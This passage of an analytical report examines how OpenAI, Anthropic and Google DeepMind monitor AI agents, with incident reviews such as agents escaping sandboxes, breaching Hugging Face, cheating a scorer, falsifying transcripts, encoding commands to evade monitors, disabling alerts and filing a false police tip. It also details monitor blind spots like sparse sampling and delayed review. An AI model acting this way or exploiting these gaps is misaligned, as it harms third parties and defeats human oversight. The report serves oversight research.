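This makes labels a serious limitation. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) addresses the shortage of examples of rare misbehaviour. On spam and honesty tasks with only a few examples of the target behaviour, probes trained with many added normal examples worked better on average than probes trained on equal numbers of each. This helps with rare problems that are already known, but not with problems that nobody has described. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether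 its own probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

An earlier experiment by Anthropic suggests that a probe's training labels may not need to match the misbehaviour exactly. The researchers used models deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. They built a probe by comparing activations after "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, even though it was built without any examples of insecure code. Anthropic left open whether deception that arose naturally, rather than through deliberate training, would be as easy to detect.

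A probe may also detect something that often accompanies misbehaviour rather than the misbehaviour itself. If every cheating example involves editing a test file, the probe may learn to recognise test files. Google's results show signs of this problem, since the selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions but only 0.7% of ordinary requests. Flash, which reads the text, had a larger gap (14.1% against 0.3%), so reading the text doesn't solve the problem.

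The opposite problem is a signal that covers only part of the behaviour. According to a summary in OpenAI's *Research and releases*, models' reasoning about how a task will be monitored or rewarded seems to involve several overlapping processes, so a probe that reads one of them could miss the others. Tests on unfamiliar material help expose both problems, so *Prompted to Discriminate* tests every probe on benchmarks it was not trained on. The paper found that instructions tailored to one benchmark worked worse on other kinds of material, and recommends broad descriptions instead.

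The hardest test for internal signals may come when developers train models on them. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire did this in November 2026. In one experiment, models had to solve mathematics puzzles and were told not to open an answer file they had access to. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire's method also rewards a model according to its internal signals, and the company says this sharply reduces cheating. So far it has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones.

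Training could weaken the signal that the probe detects without reducing the cheating, as with the penalties on written reasoning that Baker and colleagues tested. The probe's score would fall whether the model cheated less or only the signal weakened. In the puzzle experiment, researchers can tell which happened by checking whether the model opened the answer file, but there is no such independent check for many of the behaviours that make internal monitoring attractive.

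## What AI companies find when they monitor models in use

A company that monitors agents doing real work can see how they behave in situations that nobody designed as a test, but unlike researchers running an experiment, it doesn't know beforehand which transcripts contain misbehaviour. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described how they monitor agents inside their own companies, and some of what they had found.

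### OpenAI's first five months

By March 2026, OpenAI had spent five months monitoring the coding agents its staff use. The main monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time, and read everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. OpenAI said the monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with most of the rest coming from custom or local set-ups. The system sent more serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

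IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Assuming at least 20 million sessions, that is at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions.

Some agents encoded their commands to get past a monitor, called other copies of the model to get around a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed this to models trying too hard to finish the user's task, especially when the request inadvertently encouraged them to work around limits. It had found no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging in real use.

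An agent's motive can be hard to establish even from a full transcript. In one session, an automated process kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of these messages, the agent began to reply with its own instructions, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused, while some outsiders thought it was trying to stop the questions, and what the agent wrote fits either explanation.

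The absence of top-severity alerts is reassuring only if the monitor can recognise serious sabotage. Suppose five of the sessions contained it. A monitor with 50% recall would have a 3% chance of missing all five, and one with 10% recall a 59% chance. OpenAI could not yet measure how much its monitor missed, but found that it had flagged every case employees reported independently, plus others. This is a fairly easy test, because employees are most likely to notice misbehaviour that an agent does nothing to hide.

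OpenAI ran several monitors over each session, some of them using older models. This should reduce the risk that a monitor makes the same mistakes as the agent or deliberately hides what the agent did wrong.

### A monitor that can pause a session

The March system alerted reviewers but left the agent running. After OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox to publish results on GitHub, the company suspended staff access to the model and built a monitor that can pause the agent's work. The monitor follows the whole session and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. After a pause, the user examines what happened and decides whether the agent may continue.

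This gives the decision to the user, who knows best what the agent was supposed to do. Monitors of coding agents often misjudge that. But the user also wants the task finished, and may approve something that a security team would stop.

When OpenAI replayed some of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and the company rated everything the new ones missed as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the agent's commands kept hanging, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out before it ran, so "low severity" seems a generous rating.

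OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. Several weeks after restoring access, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

### The four layers of the October system

By late October, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to training and evaluation. OpenAI numbers the layers of the new system from 0 to 3. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and a comparison of the three companies by Diario TI (2026) explain what each layer does:

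| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activity | Flags anything that might be a concern, and accepts many false alarms |
| 1: model-based reviewer | The recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's wider history, including text it no longer has in view | Reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to check evidence |
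| 3: automated investigation | The transcript alongside network logs and other records | Decides whether to alert a person; covers sensitive workloads only |

OpenAI doesn't fully trust the probes to recognise unfamiliar misbehaviour, so layer 0 also passes on a random 5% of the activity it hasn't flagged. The company can use this sample to estimate what the probes miss. The sample is unlikely to catch any particular act, since an act the probes miss has only a 5% chance of being passed on.

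Reinforcement learning of the most advanced models and OpenAI's internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, skip layer 0 and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit reports that this is because the probes are so sensitive. Presumably they would flag so much of this traffic that filtering it first would save little.

For these two workloads, the reviewer reads the record at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. A capable agent can work for a long time within one turn, so OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

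Layer 2 has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may need someone to step in, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers would want to study. Separating them makes sense because an alert that interrupts someone has to be right more often than a research lead. At layer 3, the network logs can reveal a connection that doesn't appear in the transcript.

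### Coverage, cost and who gets the alert

Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most of the work done by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools, and in most other settings inside and outside the company.

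OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computation that the monitored models use to produce their output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Most of that probably goes to language models reading transcripts, since probes need almost no extra computation. A spokesperson said that customers would not be charged for it. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so the total computation used for monitoring is unknown.

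High coverage doesn't guarantee a quick response. OpenAI sends the most urgent alerts to its security and training teams. Outside the training of frontier models, however, it alerts the people responsible only during working hours, and it has turned these notifications off for internal Codex traffic, Diario TI reports. If an evaluation goes wrong at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it could be 63 hours before anyone looks at it at 9 a.m. on Monday. Diario TI also lists false alarms as a limit on the notifications, so low precision may be part of the reason OpenAI restricts them.

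### What OpenAI's monitors found, and what they could not show

In a December 2026 post, OpenAI described an agent that disabled part of the safeguards, apparently while trying to follow an instruction. A user had told the agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from security monitoring, so it disabled the alerts. In September, the monitors had also detected a model reaching the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be isolated.

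OpenAI also uses the monitors on training runs. It tracks how often they flag a model during reinforcement learning, to spot new unwanted behaviours and the return of old ones. Based on the results, it may continue, change or pause the run.

The December post acknowledges several weaknesses in such observations. Researchers at an AI company do unusual work, so their agents may behave differently elsewhere. Users and tasks change from one model to the next, which makes comparisons difficult. A new model that gets harder assignments may trigger more flags even if it behaves better on any given task. When a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the agent would have done next.

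Rare failures are the hardest to study by monitoring models in use. A failure that happens once in ten million sessions may not appear for months, and it is better to find the worst ones before they reach users. OpenAI therefore has auditor agents try to provoke misbehaviour, changing the task or the environment after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

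### Monitoring OpenAI's customers

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models run their agents on their own systems, which limits what OpenAI can see and stop. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for these developers, shows that coverage depends on how their software connects to the model:

| Type of request | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can OpenAI stop it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
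| Responses API, with a method that links successive requests | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a method | Yes | No, but the developer can receive an alert |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

The middle row shows why detection and response need separate attention. The system may correctly detect that an agent is exceeding its instructions, but if it can't link the next request to the same conversation, it can't block that request.

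The review runs asynchronously, and stopping a conversation doesn't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI tells developers that a flag doesn't prove the agent did anything wrong, that the monitoring can miss problems, and that they should still require human approval for consequential actions.

### Anthropic's delayed review

Anthropic described its internal monitoring in a risk report published in August 2026, which covers events up to 15 July. The system reads transcripts of internal use after the fact. Diario TI reports that the monitoring models are weaker than the models they check. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor, which avoids the risk of teaching them to hide their intentions.

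OpenAI did the opposite in March, using its strongest model as the main monitor. A stronger monitor is more likely to understand what a capable agent is doing, while a weaker one costs less to run and is less likely to share the agent's particular faults. The earlier results on shared errors give some reason to use both.

Coverage varies by type of traffic. Anthropic runs two after-the-fact monitors at various sampling rates, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026). When a model reasons at length in common agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 reviews every completion (the text the agent produces) but is not given the surrounding material. Diario TI gives a sampling rate of 0.2% for some other traffic.

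At that rate, a single bad transcript has a one in 500 chance of being in the sample. If an agent misbehaved in 100 separate sessions, the monitor would have only an 18% chance of reading at least one of them, and it would take about 350 sessions to raise that chance to 50%. Sampling this sparsely can help estimate how common a frequent problem is, but it's a poor way to catch a rare and serious one. Anthropic's incidents during cybersecurity evaluations were in this sparsely sampled traffic.

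Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use happens where it has monitoring, but gives no percentages. "Most" could mean 55% or 99%, and the difference matters a great deal if a single harmful act is enough to cause serious damage. METR, which reviewed the report in October, also found that human review ran days behind, which may be acceptable for studying how a model tends to behave but is far too slow to interrupt an agent.

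The observations affected Anthropic's assessment. According to ai.rud.is, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", mainly because of one serious incident, while acknowledging that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating seems right, because an argument that predicted very little trouble should lose some credibility when trouble occurs, even if nobody has found the flaw in it.

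The same report disclosed a gap in a different kind of monitoring, the filters that look for users seeking help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that these filters did not protect the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so these platforms would have logged no flags during that period, however many dangerous requests the contractors made.

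### Google DeepMind's million tasks

Google DeepMind treats its own agents as possible insider threats because they could evade monitoring, misuse sensitive access or quietly sabotage their work, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026).

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype that reviews coding agents' work asynchronously and passes findings to people. It classifies each flagged event using a list of threats based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that human attackers use. By June 2026, the team had analysed a million coding tasks. Most flagged events did not come from hostile intent. Often the agent had misunderstood something or been too eager to achieve the user's goal.

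OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in March with a different system and different models, which makes the finding more believable. The finding also fits the database case, where an eager agent could do as much damage as a malicious one. If most problems start this way, clearer instructions and narrower permissions could prevent many of them before a monitor has to act.

But the finding covers only flagged events, and hostile acts might be less likely to get flagged, because an agent with a hostile aim has a reason to hide what it is doing and one that misunderstands an instruction doesn't. Shah and Flynn also say "the majority" without giving the number of flags, the size of the majority or the share of false alarms. If the majority were 60%, the other 40% would still need explaining.

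The prototype helped the team build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of Google's agents, to respond to problems such as accidental data deletion. DeepMind's wider plan has four levels of detection, based on how well a model could evade monitoring, and three levels of response, based on how much harm the model could do. The responses range from delayed review to blocking in advance.

DeepMind proposes sensible measures for its monitoring (coverage, recall and time to response), but Shah and Four Flynn, the company's vice-president of security, publish no figures for them. Flynn told Fortune that part of the plan was already in production, but according to Diario TI, the company has not specified which part.

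### Looking for unknown failures in public conversations

All these monitors look for agents exceeding their authority. Chatbots talking to the public can fail in many other ways, and a company may not know what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) treats a user becoming more upset or discouraged during a conversation as a sign that the model may have done something wrong.

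A reasoning model first looks for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. It then checks whether the chatbot did anything that might have caused this, quotes the evidence and grades the severity from 0 to 7. Finally, the software groups similar cases so that researchers can see common themes without anyone having to list the failures in advance.

The method found some failures that would be difficult to spot from the model's answer alone. One user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The chatbot supplied a macro that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. Only the user's annoyed reply revealed the mistake. In another conversation, the chatbot promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times, so the user waited for hours.

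Conversations in which the mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written guidance on how its models should behave. Searching these conversations helps find violations, but misses most of them. For example, if the mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain violations compared with 1% of the rest, the search would cover 200 conversations with violations and miss 900.

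It will also miss failures that please the user. Someone who gets flattery or a comforting falsehood may leave the conversation happier. Sheahan found a related case in which the chatbot helped a user with a plan to make a girl cry. The search caught it because the user was becoming anxious about getting a reply from her. If the plan had gone well, the user's mood might not have dropped, and the girl wasn't in the conversation to show her distress.

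More capable models did better at this work. On a test set, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the older o3, which beat the still older o1, both in grading severity and in F1, a score that combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 depends on how common bad behaviour is, because precision does, and bad behaviour was more common in Sheahan's test set than it is in real traffic. For example, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have an F1 of 0.86 if half the cases were bad, but 0.24 if 1% were. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than their scores.

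To check the whole method, Sheahan compared different versions of ChatGPT. The results matched complaints people had already made, such as that GPT-5 seemed less warm than GPT-4o. This suggests that the method can detect large differences that many users notice, but it doesn't show that the method can detect the subtle failures it is meant to discover.

### How privacy limits the evidence

Anthropic faced the privacy problem earlier with Clio, a system it described in December 2024 for studying how people use Claude. A model summarised each conversation, and software grouped similar summaries. Analysts saw a description of each group instead of the conversations. To protect individuals, the system left out groups with too few users. Clio is good for learning what large numbers of people do, but it is less suitable for finding a failure that has happened only twice, because leaving out small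 groups also removes rare events.

OpenAI's search covers only users whose settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models. These users may differ from the rest. For example, a law firm or hospital that refuses permission might see failures that seldom occur in ordinary chats, and the search would miss them.

Privacy also restricts who can read the records. In OpenAI's internal monitoring, people see only the interactions that the monitor flags, which the company presents as a way to limit human review. But a company needs a sample of unflagged transcripts to estimate recall, so protecting those transcripts more strictly makes it harder to learn what the monitor misses.

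When OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, business customers receive at most a category of concern, with no transcript or detailed report. Customers whose data OpenAI agrees not to keep may not receive even the category. They have to work out what the agent did from their own records, if they kept any.

### The gap between tests and real use

A company can also use real conversations to test a new model before anyone uses it. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. For agents, a separate language model imitates the tools, using a saved copy of the user's code and the results of the original commands. Because every model starts from the same point, OpenAI can compare them more fairly than by counting flags in live use.

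The simulation isn't perfect, and an agent may notice a tool response that doesn't make sense. OpenAI warned in its December post that a test environment which seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

OpenAI recently studied models that often reason about how a task is graded, and found that they obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One might expect the opposite from a model that recognises it is being tested. The company's experiments suggest that the result depends partly on how the model interprets the test's purpose. For instance, a model might treat a warning as part of a puzzle in which the goal is to get past it.

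Tests can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so a test result may be a reasonable guide to which of two models is safer, even if it is a bad guide to how often either will misbehave.

### Comparing the three companies

The published accounts differ in detail, so the comparison is only approximate:

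| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated coverage | All training runs, evaluations and tool use for models at the level of GPT-6 Astra or above; all internal Codex traffic | Most high-risk internal use, with no percentage; some traffic only through a 0.2% sample | A million coding tasks in a prototype, with no percentage |
| Delay | Alerts within minutes, but notifications for some work only in office hours or not at all | Review after the fact, with people days behind | Review after the fact in the prototype; live monitoring for Gemini Spark |
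| Published outside review | METR and Redwood Research, July to August 2026 | METR, March and October 2026 | Diario TI found none |

OpenAI has published the most about its coverage and appears to have the fastest alerts. This is partly because its account is the most recent. It dates from late October, while Anthropic's data stops in mid-July and DeepMind's account is older still.

Outside testers found gaps in coverage at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies could remove confidential material before the testers published. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to ask for an external review of the August report. The commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power. No review of DeepMind's system has been published, so readers have only the company's word about it, though this doesn't make the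 system worse.

All three rely heavily on reading the chain of thought, which can backfire. In one incident from METR's work on Anthropic, involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. The model had probably convinced itself that its actions were justified, and the monitor accepted the explanation. This is a single incident, and controlled experiments have generally found that reasoning helps monitors, but it suggests running a second check based only on the actions.

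The companies' counts can't be combined or ranked. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts reflect its own definition of "moderate", and DeepMind's million tasks may be longer or shorter than OpenAI's sessions. A company with a strict monitor and wide coverage will also report more problems than one that looks less carefully, so a ranking by count would favour companies with weaker monitoring.

Changes in one company's figures over time are also hard to interpret. If OpenAI reported half as many alerts next year, the cause could be better behaviour, a higher alert threshold or models that are harder to monitor. Outsiders could tell these apart only if the company also published its monitoring coverage, the share of alerts that proved real, and recall on misbehaviour planted in live traffic. Even then, they would need access to the records to check that the company had graded the cases fairly.

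## Incidents that monitors caught, missed or caught late

After an incident, investigators can often establish when the unwanted act happened, when a monitor raised an alarm and when a person stepped in. Incidents are therefore more informative than alert counts, which reveal little about whether anybody acts on an alert in time. The best documented incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

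### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an incident involving agents that were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could fetch software from a shared server. Agents used this server to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

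OpenAI monitored its research network with a conventional security tool. But Diario TI reports that the company was not running its misalignment monitors, which read agents' reasoning and actions, on these evaluations. It had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents.

Even so, people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the shared server, the security tool raised an alert about suspicious network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server. This time responders discovered the administrator access,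 took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt server, and by 00:06 UTC the next day agents were on the internet again.

The alert of 27 June was correct, came two weeks before the breach and led responders to the right cause, but the decision that followed was wrong. Scanning a network may not have looked alarming in a hacking test. The responders' findings also weren't shared widely enough. When staff repaired the server in July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The repair closed the routes that the agents had used, but the agents found another.

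Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The criticism seems right about the 5 July alert, because responders knew by then that agents had taken over a server. The June decision is harder to judge without knowing how many similar alerts the same staff had rightly dismissed.

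### How OpenAI learned of the breach

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected any OpenAI data.

OpenAI's own security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after detecting unusual use of accounts. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's internal systems as well as Hugging Face, and the internal activity triggered the alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took control of a machine outside their sandbox and read 956 stored secrets, which Axios points out included credentials for the security tool's own sensors. The alert came before the worst of this activity, so a faster response could have prevented much of it.

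The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The companies then realised, nine days after the breach began, that they were probably investigating the same event.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw the incident mainly as a security issue. This matters for monitoring because security teams look for intruders, and this activity came from the company's own test. OpenAI now plans to define in advance which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run. Under its rule for severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the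 run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

### What the replay shows

After the incident, OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring system over the recorded activity. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an alert reached the security team about half an hour after the first escape from the sandbox, over 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

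It isn't clear which event the replay's lead of just over 30 hours is measured from. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. An agent's later escape from its sandbox, on the night of 9 July, fits the 30-hour figure much better. If the lead is measured from that night, agents had already been online for nearly two days when the alarm would have sounded.

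Replaying a known incident gives weaker evidence than catching one live. OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, and says its searches of past runs became better at finding such behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". The same knowledge may have shaped the monitors. If so, the replay is little evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack. A fairer test would be to freeze the system and then replay an incident discovered later.

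A replay of one incident also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm every 30 minutes, whatever the agents were doing, would have passed. In live use, somebody would have had to notice the alert among others. The recorded agents can't react, so the replay doesn't show whether they would have found another route after staff intervened.

The larger problem is that the replay tests only detection, while earlier alerts had already given OpenAI time to act. A warning 30 hours before the breach would not have helped if staff had responded to it as they did to the alert two weeks before the breach.

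The replay does have some value, because it uses real misbehaviour instead of planted examples and a failure would have been damning. OpenAI reports a second retrospective test that is less open to the hindsight objection. It ran auto-review, the synchronous reviewer from its coding product, over some of the runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI already offered auto-review to customers but had not used it on these evaluations. If the company tested the version that existed in July, knowledge of the incident can't have influenced the design. However, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the main replay.

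### A live catch in September

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. This time the misalignment monitors were running, and they flagged the connection within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

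This is better evidence than the replay because the monitors had to pick the event out of ordinary traffic, and somebody had to respond without knowing it was serious. Eighteen minutes would be fast enough to interrupt an operation that takes days, like the one in July, but far too slow to stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

It is still only one catch, of a kind OpenAI had particular reason to look for after July, and it can't show how many other connections the monitors missed. OpenAI also looks for misses by simulating attacks and auditing its current traffic.

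### Claude's cybersecurity evaluations

Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI made the Hugging Face incident public. It found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and it stopped all such evaluations the same day. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses against misuse were off, so it took up to three months to discover the incidents.

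Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a deliberate first search for incidents missed one. An AI agent went through about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, but the search overlooked a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

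Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a weak test of recall. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time if its chances of catching each were independent. That chance was probably higher, because all four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so a search that recognised one would be more likely to recognise the rest.

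OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off safeguards so that the evaluations would measure the models' full capabilities. This is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks attacks, but a much weaker reason to go without a monitor that only observes, because such a monitor would not affect the score unless the model noticed it and changed its behaviour.

Anthropic has since introduced a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that checks in real time for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ends one evaluation task needlessly, which is a fairly small harm compared with a miss that could affect another organisation.

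### The false police tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person in the area who matched the description.

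The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip never reached detectives because the recipient's website had marked it as spam, which was the only check known to have worked in time. Officials did not explain why the website marked it as spam.

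Sparse sampling may explain much of the delay, since Anthropic's monitors read only 0.2% of some internal traffic and this session may have been in that traffic. This explanation is an inference from the sampling rate.

Even a monitor that read every session might have missed the false witness statement, because the instructions did not forbid Claude to send forms. They banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, so a monitor that enforced this list would have had to decide whether a false witness statement was "destructive". A monitor that looked for agents getting around restrictions might also have missed it, since Claude did not have to get around any.

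Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted on real websites. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. That seems a fair description of the outcome, but the spam filter helped limit the harm. On a website without one, the same tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

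In October 2026, agents at OpenAI weakened monitoring during routine coding work, so coverage can shrink without any person deciding to reduce it.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

After monitoring failed, OpenAI brought in the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe this work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board.

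Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They used roughly $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went on analysing messages. At the same rate, the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second-stage search would cost around $2.8 billion to investigate. Most of those are probably much shorter, but an investigation this thorough is possible only for a small number of sessions.

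The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. According to Greenblatt (2026), they developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

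Some mistakes in the reconstruction lasted for weeks. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a joint project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. They had also written two versions of their report before OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts, and that set was still missing a small part of the activity.

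The AI analysts' counts depended heavily on definitions. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave about 50%. Another search found 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had falsified a tool's output. That search missed other cases, including tampering by the agent that had started the main message board.

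The two published investigations also disagree about whether tampering affected the record. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified output in transcripts that they regarded as the real record. They saw only small tests of this falsification and could not rule out subtler uses. It also affects replays, because a monitor that reads an altered transcript is judging partly false evidence. However, the agents had to take visible steps to set up the falsification, and a monitor could look for those steps.

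The agents' motive is disputed too. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The second reading better explains why agents that already had a way to produce the answers kept going.

The investigation doesn't show how well OpenAI responded, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the company's safeguards, its response and the earlier incidents in training. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself, although the company had little to gain by inventing it.

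### Where monitoring failed

| Incident | From the act to an alert or discovery | What people did next | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents gain control of a shared server, June | About a day | Investigated, but let the run continue | Response |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July | Nine days until OpenAI made the connection | Blocked the evaluation and contacted Hugging Face | Coverage |
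| OpenAI agents attack internal systems, 19 July | Alert came before the most serious acts | Began stopping runs after five and a half hours | Response |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet in training, September | Up to 15 minutes | Began review within three minutes, then paused training | Isolation; the monitoring worked |
| Claude enters real systems during evaluations, January to July | Up to about seven months | Stopped cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review | Coverage |
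| Claude sends a false police tip, July | 72 days | Told the police nine days later | Probably coverage, and perhaps the specification |

In each of these cases, either no suitable monitor was reading the relevant transcript at the time, or people responded slowly to an alert or decided to carry on despite it. There is no good evidence in any of them that a monitor read the transcript at the time and failed to recognise the problem. Much of the misbehaviour was easy to recognise. OpenAI says the agents were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer, so even a fairly ordinary chain-of-thought monitor would have had plenty of evidence.

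A list like this probably underrepresents detectors' failures, because it includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. A later search can reveal what happened in transcripts that nobody was monitoring. But when a monitor has read a transcript and wrongly cleared it, people have less reason to look again, and a later search with a similar model may repeat the mistake.

Selected cases can't show how often such incidents happen. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The first rate is much higher mainly because that search concentrated on sessions in which Claude might have had internet access. Neither rate shows how often incidents happen in Claude's ordinary work.

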